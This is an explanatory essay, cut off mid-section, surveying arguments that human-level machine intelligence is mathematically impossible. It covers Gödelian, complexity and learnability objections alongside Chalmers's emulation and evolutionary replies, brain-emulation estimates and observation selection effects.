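# Is human-level machine intelligence mathematically impossible? The arguments and the replies

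## What would a proof that machines cannot match humans have to show?

An impossibility argument claims that mathematics, rather than a shortage of money, time or skill, prevents anyone from ever building a machine with human-level intelligence. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published one in 1961. The logician Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and Lucas concluded from this that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a related argument. More recent critics start from other premises. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that nobody can program a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality, and they have since extended the claim to all of human intelligence. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming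 AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offered a proof, the "Ingenia theorem", that learning human-like behaviour from data would take too long to be practical.

These critics do not all claim the same thing, and evidence against one of them can leave another untouched.

### Performance and consciousness

Human-level machine intelligence is the ability of a machine to do the full range of intellectual tasks that a typical human can do. It is also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), where "general" distinguishes it from "narrow" systems, such as a program that can only play chess. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) described three levels of machine intelligence. A machine at the first level is at least as intelligent as an average human, and one at the second is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third level is superintelligence,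 which exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

The singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a rapid climb up this scale. The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. A machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than humans can, and its successor could do the same. This process cannot begin if human-level machines are impossible. Some writers use "singularity" for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite, but Chalmers uses it only for Good's mechanism.

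Whether a machine that performed like a human would also have a mind is a separate dispute. The philosophers John Searle (1980) and Ned Block (1981) argued that even a successful emulation of the brain, meaning a computer that runs a model of a brain closely enough to reproduce its capacities, might have no mind and no real intelligence. Chalmers disagrees and holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a human would share the inner life too. But he shows that the argument about superintelligence can proceed without settling this dispute, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. He also observes that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. A proof that machines cannot match humans in Chalmers's sense therefore has to concern what machines can do, since a proof that no machine can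 be conscious would leave open whether a machine could do a scientist's work.

### Computable, tractable and learnable problems

A problem is computable if some step-by-step procedure solves every instance of it, however long that takes. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently defined this idea precisely in 1936, Turing by describing an idealised device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules. A Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer can.

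Some problems are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program H could always do this correctly, one could write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the reverse of whatever H outputs about it, so H is wrong. Therefore no program can solve the halting problem, however fast the hardware it runs on.

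A computable problem may still be intractable, which means that the time or memory needed to solve it grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. A method that tries every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices needs 2ⁿ steps. At a billion steps a second, 60 choices take about 37 years, and 100 choices take about 4 × 10¹³ years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Even on the slower computer, a method that needs *n*³ steps would handle 100 choices in a thousandth of a second.

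Computer scientists generally call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. As *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) explains, the class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve within such a bound, and the class NP contains those whose solutions it can check within such a bound. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most specialists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem.

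NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It is commonly believed that no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but typical instances, or the ones somebody actually needs to solve, may be easier. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) illustrates the difference with SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables meets every condition on a list. SAT is NP-hard in general, but if each condition involves only two variables, a fast method finds the answer however long the list is. A proof that human-level intelligence is intractable must therefore show that the task itself is hard, not just that it belongs to a wider family with hard members.

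The word "complexity" has two meanings that are easily confused here. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), separates the theory of how many resources a computation needs from the "other" complexity theory, which studies complex systems, meaning systems of many interacting parts whose behaviour changes with their history and surroundings. Even if the brain is a complex system, nothing follows about NP-hardness.

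Machines today mostly acquire their abilities from examples, so it also matters whether a task is learnable, meaning that a system can acquire it from a practical number of examples in a practical time. Some tasks are easy to perform but, as far as anyone knows, not learnable. For example, a computer can almost instantly apply a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles a message into a short code, but examples of messages and their codes are of no known help in predicting the code for a new message.

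Whether a system learns a task depends heavily on its inductive bias, the assumptions about the data that are built into it before training. The "No Free Lunch" theorems imply that, averaged over every possible problem, no learning method beats any other. A method does well on real problems because its assumptions suit them. Convolutional neural networks, for instance, detect local patterns and process a pattern the same way wherever it occurs in a picture, so they learn easily from photographs, where such patterns are common.

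Human learners have the same sort of biases. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects its million or so fibres in a random but fixed order. No information is lost, but LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex is suited to input in which neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the scene.

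### Kinds of sceptical claim

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, groups sceptical arguments by the limit each one invokes. It covers language models that generate text piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it, but most of the classes apply equally to other machines. The table restates them for machines in general and adds the arguments that belong to each.

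| Claim about human-level performance | Meaning | Arguments of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Not computable | No step-by-step procedure produces it | Lucas and Penrose, from Gödel's theorems; the argument that no procedure can list all the uses of an object |
| Intractable | A procedure exists but needs too much time or memory | Jerry Fodor, from the difficulty of working out what is relevant |
| Not learnable | A practical procedure exists, but a machine cannot acquire it from a feasible amount of data | van Rooij and colleagues |
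| Not representable | No setting of this kind of machine's adjustable parts would produce it | Proofs about the limits of particular language-model designs |
| Not a computation | Human thought is not a computational process, so computing is the wrong kind of thing | Often the underlying point of arguments from Gödel |

The classification of Penrose, Fodor and van Rooij is Guerzhoy's own. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that obtaining a human-like system from data is intractable, so the word "intractable" in their abstract need not put their paper in a different row. Guerzhoy does not classify the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain follows symbolic rules. As Chalmers reads him, Dreyfus allowed that the brain may be another sort of mechanism, such as a neural network. On that reading, the nearest class is "not representable", if "machine" means a rule-following program.

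Guerzhoy also separates critics who say that a task *is* uncomputable or intractable, and so must prove it, from those who conjecture that it *may be*. He puts Fodor in the second group, because Fodor does not claim that humans always solve the relevance problem exactly.

On his analysis, a surprising number of arguments concern learnability. LeCun, for example, has argued that language models lack a model of the world. Mathematicians have proved that large enough neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so what such systems can represent is less in doubt than whether training on text would ever produce the right function.

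The argument in Landgrebe and Smith (2026), *Why machines will still not rule the world*, does not fit neatly into any of the classes. They claim that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being, whether by writing equations, by measuring a brain in order to simulate it, or by training a network on data. The part about training is a claim about learnability, but the rest concerns what scientists can find out and write down, and Guerzhoy's scheme has no row for that. Landgrebe and Smith say that speed and hardware are beside the point, and they accept that the capacity of neural networks to represent functions is not the bottleneck. They are strict materialists, so they do not appeal to anything immaterial. They also do not claim that a brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew the right equations. However, they write that processes nobody can model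 mathematically are not computable, which makes their argument harder to classify because it uses "computable" in a looser sense than Turing's.

### Three senses of "impossible"

Critics also use "impossible" in senses of different strength. Some things are impossible in principle because assuming they exist leads to a contradiction, as with the program H, and no invention will change that. Others are infeasible in practice. A search through 2¹⁰⁰ combinations would end eventually, but it would take longer than anyone could wait, so solving the problem would require a method that avoids the search. Still others are impossible only with current methods.

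Showing that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems does not prove that no mathematics ever could. William Rapaport calls the first claim an "Epistemic Cannot" and the second a "Logical Cannot" in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), his review of Landgrebe and Smith's 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, objects that they assert the logical claim but defend the epistemic one. They cite the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility but give no comparable proof. The difficulty remains in their later paper, where they describe such models as unobtainable "in-practice" and grant that this is compatible with simulating a brain in principle, yet still conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

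A limit of current methods can be mistaken for a more fundamental one. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller observed that GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, could not correctly complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". They argued that the task was beyond any language model that learns from text alone. Guerzhoy cites the success of the next model, GPT-3, as apparent evidence against them.

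### The burden of proof

A proof that machines cannot match humans would need an exact definition of "human-level", which does not yet exist. Guerzhoy makes this objection to the Ingenia theorem in his 2024 paper, arguing that nobody can derive a mathematical result about the distribution of human behaviour (how likely each response is in each situation) without first defining that distribution mathematically. Informal definitions lead to different conclusions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measures these with psychologists' tests of human cognition, and reports that the AI systems of the time lacked many core abilities. A few months later, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues wrote in *Nature* that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines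 already existed.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. This makes it harder to claim that machines have reached human level, but it is a bigger problem for an impossibility proof. A mathematician cannot prove a theorem about an undefined quantity, while employers can agree that a machine does a job as well as a person without formally defining the job. Rapaport suggests accommodating the vagueness by treating human level as a range of abilities, since there is no generic human brain to copy. A machine would then need only to fall within that range.

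The proof must also show that the limit applies to machines but not to humans. No computer can solve the halting problem for every program, but this would separate computers from people only if people could do so, and nobody has shown that they can. Guerzhoy raises a further difficulty for arguments from intractability, assuming the mind is physical. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human-level language. If no physical process could produce them tractably, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. A critic who assumes that P and NP differ may therefore be assuming part of the conclusion. However, evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with, so its success does not prove that engineers can repeat it within a useful time.

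Finally, the proof must not hold machines to a standard that humans fail to meet. Landgrebe and Smith write in their book that for a machine meant to replace humans in natural environments "inexact predictions are insufficient". Rapaport replies that humans do not predict exactly either. To match human drivers, a self-driving car must have no more serious accidents than they do, but it does not need a mathematical guarantee of safety. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes a passage in which Turing took the same view of the argument from Gödel. He said that the argument depends on a machine that never makes mistakes, and that intelligence does not require this.

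An argument about "general" intelligence can set a standard above human ability without readers noticing. Yampolskiy imagines a company unveiling a human-level AI that cannot multiply 317 by 913 and explaining that most people can't either. He reserves "AGI" for a system that can learn anything learnable, a standard no human meets. A proof that no machine can be general in his sense would not show that machines cannot match humans.

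## Why do singularity theorists think human-level machines can be built?

Singularity theorists mostly argue from minds that already exist. The human brain is a physical object with human-level intelligence, and natural selection produced it without a designer. They conclude that engineers should be able to produce such intelligence too, by copying the brain or finding another design. Chalmers turned these ideas into two arguments with explicit premises, so that a critic would have to say which premise is false.

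The conclusion of both arguments is that, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He chose a long period because earlier forecasts, such as Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, had been much bolder. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

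A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war would be a defeater, as would a ban on the research. A proof that nobody can build a human-level machine would not be one, because it would show that the capacity never existed. Chalmers admits that the distinction is blurry, since a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a lack of capacity. This matters for arguments about intractability. If a human-level machine needed more computing power than anyone could ever assemble, a defender could call the shortage a defeater and keep the conclusion, but the conclusion would then not indicate whether anyone could build the machine.

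### The emulation argument

The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate it before long.
3. An emulation of it would be a human-level AI.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every organ other than the brain appears to be a machine in this sense. Someone who denies that the brain is one would most naturally argue that a nonphysical mind changes what the brain does, in ways no engineer could reproduce. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical. He sees little evidence for this stronger claim, but he does not consider the matter entirely settled. Penrose's view that the brain relies on noncomputable quantum processes does not contradict the premise, because engineers might build a device that uses the same processes.

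The third premise follows almost by definition. An emulation would reproduce the approximate patterns of human behaviour, and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

Most of the dispute is therefore about the second premise. Chalmers derives it from the claims that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely and that simulating a machine's microphysics closely enough emulates the machine. He adds that scientists keep getting better at simulating biological systems and that he sees no limit to this progress. But the claims about microphysics show only that emulation is possible in principle. Simulating every molecule in a brain might need more computing power than anyone will ever have, so a defender who says emulation will come "before long" must show that a much coarser model would be enough.

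The emulation argument does not depend on machine learning, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats emulation as a separate route to AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof that machines cannot learn human behaviour from examples, but such a proof would leave this route open.

### What an emulation would require

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the most detailed attempt to work out how coarse a model could be in *Whole Brain Emulation*. In their terms, a simulation mimics only a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes. They proposed to scan one particular brain, turn the scan into a software model, and run it on a computer.

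To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into thin slices and photograph the slices under a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, and experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford agreed that each point in the image should measure about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Software would then have to trace every neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses (the connections between neurons) and estimate from the images how each neuron and synapse behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that modellers would need to know the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but little about how the brain produces thought. In the same way, a programmer can run an old game on an emulated console without knowing how the game works.

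The computing power needed depends on how much detail the model must include. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail. For most of them, they estimate the power needed to run a human brain in real time and the first year in which $1 million would buy that much. They give two dates because supercomputers had been improving faster than ordinary computers. The table shows five of the levels.

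| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year, at the supercomputer rate | Year, at the ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | The same, plus concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
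| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Most of the workshop's participants expected a model between levels 4 and 6 to be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. At the slower rate of improvement, this would take a budget of about $1 billion.

These dates depend on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that at some level above single atoms, the details below that level stop affecting the behaviour above it. Lasers have such a level, so physicists can predict how a laser's light builds up and dies away without following each atom. But no one can predict the large-scale motion of a turbulent fluid without also simulating its small eddies. Sandberg and Bostrom do not claim to know that the brain has such a level, and they write that whole brain emulation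 is infeasible if it does not.

Chaos raises a related problem. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until two copies behave quite differently, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept that an emulation would not match its original moment by moment. They point out that real brains work despite a lot of random noise, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise would do something the original brain might have done. That would be enough for human-level intelligence, which does not require predicting what a particular person will do next.

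### Brain mapping and emulation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have made the most progress on mapping. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports about ten complete connectomes of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and complete maps of the adult fruit fly's brain. The cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 for young zebrafish.

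In September 2026, Google researchers Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (2026). According to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* (2026), the map contains more than 166,000 neurons and is the largest brain reconstruction available by neuron count.

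Maps of mammalian brains still cover only fragments. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain in the 2025 review is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The largest piece of human brain is about the same size, or 0.00007% of a whole human brain. People had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

Maximilian Schons, who led the review, expects this to change quickly. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he recalls a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, and that the human labour of checking it would cost $7–21 billion. He now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough. Microscopists can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size to make it easier to image, and can use protein labels to give each neuron its own colour. An AI system then checks the tracing. He thinks a human brain emulation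 is likely within a few decades.

But a wiring map is not a working model, because it leaves out each cell's electrical properties and how chemical signals change over time. Within days of the male fly map's release, a developer used it to build a simulated network and connected it to the video game *Doom*. However, IlSoftware.it points out that the developer, not the fly's nervous system, determined which cells controlled which commands.

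Researchers need recordings from living brains to find out how the cells behave, and these are much further behind. By 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual cells. The best recordings covered about half the neurons in the worm and about 1% of those in a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to prevent complete recordings of mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. They propose instead to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then apply this to maps of larger brains. Nobody can yet reliably infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

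The worm shows how large the gap is. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. By 2025, models of the worm reproduced some basic behaviours, but Zanichelli and colleagues scored simulations of five species, including the worm, on ten aspects of realism and found none that did well on all of them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Computing power cannot be what holds back the worm models, since 302 neurons are easy to simulate. The lack of data is a serious problem for Schons's forecast, which depends heavily on the falling cost of maps. It does not show that emulation is impossible, because researchers have simply not made most of the missing measurements yet, and only complete recordings of large brains run into known physical constraints.

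Computers can already run very large simulations without this data. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that in late 2025 an international team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. No complete map of a mouse's wiring exists, so the team built the network from databases of cell types and connections, and the simulation is not a copy of any mouse's brain. Fugaku performs more than 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which may be less than half of what the 2008 roadmap requires for a human brain at level 4. At the supercomputer rate, the required power should have cost only $1 million by 2019, so the faster of the two hardware forecasts was too optimistic.

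### Complexity, self-knowledge and bodies

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Chalmers's article, ran a symposium on it with 26 contributions. Chalmers counted about four that treated a singularity as likely, another eleven or so that leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three that were mildly sceptical and about seven wholly sceptical. By his account, only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail.

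One of these three was Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies. Chalmers reports his objection as being that the brain may be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers replied that his timeline already allowed centuries for this, based on what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He thought it more than likely that by 2100 scientists would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well. He allowed another century for any remaining structure that matters inside neurons and across the whole brain, and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

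This is a reasonable answer to the objection that emulation will take longer than its enthusiasts expect, but a weaker one to Landgrebe and Smith's later argument that nobody will ever obtain the necessary model, because extra centuries do not help if no method works.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a system more intelligent than ourselves would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers answered that people could copy a brain by brute force without much theory, then learn how it works by experimenting on the copy. Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar point but concede that researchers would need some understanding of how the brain functions to know which data matter. The difficulty of working out the worm's behaviour from its wiring suggests that this concession is important.

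Other critics argued that intelligence is more than information processing. As Chalmers reads them, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen worries that AI would lack a body, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield that it would lack understanding, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn that it would lack culture. Chalmers replies that his argument does not equate intelligence with information processing. If a mind needs a body and a culture, engineers can put the AI in a robot that lives among other intelligent beings, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain.

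Simulating a body and environment would probably take little extra computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10¹⁴ operations a second for a detailed body and several times that for a convincing environment, compared with at least 10¹⁸ for a brain at level 4. Their estimate does not include other people. If an emulation needed a simulated society to develop normally, each member might need as much computing power as the emulation itself. A robot body in the real world would avoid this extra computation.

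### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's other argument is based on evolution and does not require anyone to copy a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence through a mechanical process. If a process without foresight could do this, then people, who can plan, should be able to do it too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier drawn a comparison with flight. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

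A critic can reply that evolution needed supernatural help, extraordinary luck or a history too complex for people to repeat. Plotnitsky raised the complexity objection here too. Chalmers answered that engineers do not have to repeat the history of life and need only some process, perhaps a very different one, that also produces intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) separates two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, people rerun evolution on computers by generating many programs, keeping the most intelligent and varying them. In the second, evolution's success shows only that intelligence is not extremely hard to produce, and engineers are free to find their own method.

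To see whether anyone could rerun evolution, Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much work the brains of past animals did. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, they have 10²⁴ neurons between them, and other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To fit a billion years into one, a computer would have to run all these neurons a billion times faster than life. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time, so the computer would need about 10³⁷ operations a second. For cruder and more detailed models, Shulman and Bostrom give a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. (Multiplying out their own figures gives about 10³⁴ at the lower end, so 10³¹ looks too low.)

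Even 10³¹ is about 25 trillion times the speed of Fugaku. Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2012 that a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, because natural selection also acted on traits such as immune systems and often did not favour intelligence. But nobody knows whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the reduction would be large enough.

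In the remaining version, engineers find their own method. This avoids the problem of computing power, but it requires an independent reason to think engineers are good enough at solving such problems. Like the other version, it assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

### The observation selection effect

Shulman and Bostrom explain why the evolution of intelligence on Earth does not show that intelligence evolves easily. Every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether this happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Nobody exists on the other planets to notice the failures, so the evidence comes only from planets where intelligence did evolve. This is called an observation selection effect.

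How much the effect matters depends on how people should reason from the fact of their own existence, and philosophers disagree about this. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

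According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all humans. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. You should therefore think that heads is 100 times as likely as tails, which gives it a probability of 100/101.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. Before you learn your room number, you should think tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this out, so heads and tails are then equally likely.

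The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Almost no evidence from biology could outweigh a factor that large. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some readers will object to settling a biological question with almost no biological evidence. The assumption also implies that anyone who thinks there is any chance at all that infinitely many observers like them exist should become certain of it.

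On the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence either way, but other facts about evolution can still count. The selection effect guarantees only that each step needed for human intelligence happened once, among our ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also developed impressive intelligence separately from humans. These cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal is not extremely hard.

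These animal examples do not settle how likely human-level intelligence was to evolve. Octopus brains may work in a way that could never develop into human-level intelligence, just as a chess program does not develop into a scientist. Nervous systems evolved only once, in a common ancestor of all these animals, so that step could have been very improbable. No other species has independently reached the human level either, though humans may have prevented this by occupying the niche first.

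The timing of evolution provides further evidence, some of it against the argument. The physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear on a planet that will be habitable for about 5.5 billion. If intelligence usually appeared much faster, humans would probably not have come so late. It would be a coincidence if the usual time matched the lifetime of a planet. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer than a planet lasts, so most planets never produce it.

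The same reasoning limits how many hard steps there can have been, meaning steps that would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. On a planet where all the hard steps happen in time, they tend to be spread fairly evenly, with a similar gap between the last one and the end of habitability. If there had been hundreds of hard steps, humans would probably have appeared just before Earth became uninhabitable, but Earth has about a billion habitable years left. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth. The model also implies that at most one hard step has occurred since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, about six million years ago.

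Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the claim that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, while the Self-Sampling Assumption gives it perhaps moderate support. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the Self-Indication Assumption and agrees that octopuses are relevant evidence. But he considered the doubts about complexity and selection effects serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. His case for human-level machines now rests mainly on the claim that people will be able to emulate a brain.

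## Do Gödel's theorems show that minds can do what machines cannot?

Lucas and Penrose argue that no computer, not even one running an emulation of a brain, could reproduce everything a human mind does. A computer follows formal rules, so Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply to it. They conclude that for each computer there is a truth that a human mathematician can establish but the computer cannot. Nobody in this debate disputes the theorems, but the argument also assumes that human mathematicians are consistent and can know that they are.

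### The incompleteness theorems

A formal system consists of a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A computer can check whether a proof follows the rules. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and it is sound if everything it proves is true. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers adding and multiplying whole numbers. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, states the two theorems for any formal system F that contains Peano arithmetic:

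- **First theorem:** if F is consistent, there is a true statement of arithmetic that F does not prove.
- **Second theorem:** if F is consistent, F does not prove that F is consistent.

Gödel proved the first theorem by constructing such a statement, now called the Gödel sentence of F, or G for short. The construction has four steps:

1. Give every formula and every proof in F a code number. Checking whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another is a mechanical calculation, so claims about proofs can be rewritten as claims about numbers.
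2. Take a formula with a blank in it, such as "*x* is even", and put the formula's own code number in the blank. If its code number is 5,000, the result is "5,000 is even". Logicians call this diagonalising the formula.
3. Write the formula "F has no proof of the sentence obtained by diagonalising formula number *x*". Suppose its code number is 7,000.
4. Diagonalise this formula too. The result is G: "F has no proof of the sentence obtained by diagonalising formula number 7,000". But that sentence is G itself, so G is true exactly when F does not prove it.

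Suppose F proved G. Some number would code the proof, and F could confirm this by calculation. F would then also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

The second theorem follows because this reasoning is simple enough to carry out within F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which no consistent F can do.

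Adding G to F as a new axiom does not solve the problem. The enlarged system, F₁, proves G in one line, but it also has proofs that F lacked. The formula in step 3 now has to refer to proofs in F₁, so it produces a new Gödel sentence, G₁, which F₁ does not prove if it is consistent. Adding G₁ produces a system with another Gödel sentence, G₂, and so on. Even a system that has all of these infinitely many sentences as axioms has a Gödel sentence of its own.

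Someone who adds a Gödel sentence to a system also needs to know that the system is trustworthy. Feferman gives an example in which consistency is not enough. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic produces a consistent system, by the second theorem. But the new system's Gödel sentence implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so adding that sentence creates a contradiction. Adding a Gödel sentence to a sound system cannot create a contradiction.

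### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied the first theorem to machines as follows:

1. A machine has only a definite number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. Someone could write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, which would prove exactly the arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true.
2. If this system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
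3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. The machine therefore cannot do everything that a mind can do. The same is true of any other machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

An opponent might add the missing sentence to the machine, or program it to keep adding Gödel sentences. Lucas replies that either change produces a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. He compares the debate to a game in which his opponent must name a particular machine and he then finds something it cannot do.

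The game assumes that people can always find the next sentence and know that it is true. Feferman describes Turing's 1939 study of what happens when someone keeps adding consistency statements beyond the first infinite series. Carried far enough, the process proves every true statement of the same logical form as a Gödel sentence. However, no procedure fixed in advance can organise all of the later stages. A computer therefore cannot carry out the whole process, and nobody has shown that people can.

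Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that human-level machines are impossible. Lucas concedes that the question each machine fails to answer is "rather niggling, even trivial". Few people have ever evaluated a Gödel sentence, so a machine could fail at this and still do all the tasks a typical human can do. Lucas also allows that people might one day build a system of valves and relays so complex that it answered such questions correctly. He would say that they had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine in his sense, so his conclusion does not limit what engineers can build.

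### Can people know that they are consistent?

Step 3 is the weakest part of Lucas's argument. Someone who follows Gödel's reasoning learns only that the sentence is true *if* the machine's system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, the person has to know that the system is consistent. Mathematicians have good reasons to trust Peano arithmetic, but a system that matched a human mind might be as complicated as a brain, and they might not have good reasons to trust that.

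Lucas recognised this problem and wrote that the most anyone can say is that the machine is consistent provided we are. His argument therefore requires people to know that they are consistent, and the logician Hartley Rogers had already questioned whether they could know this without becoming inconsistent.

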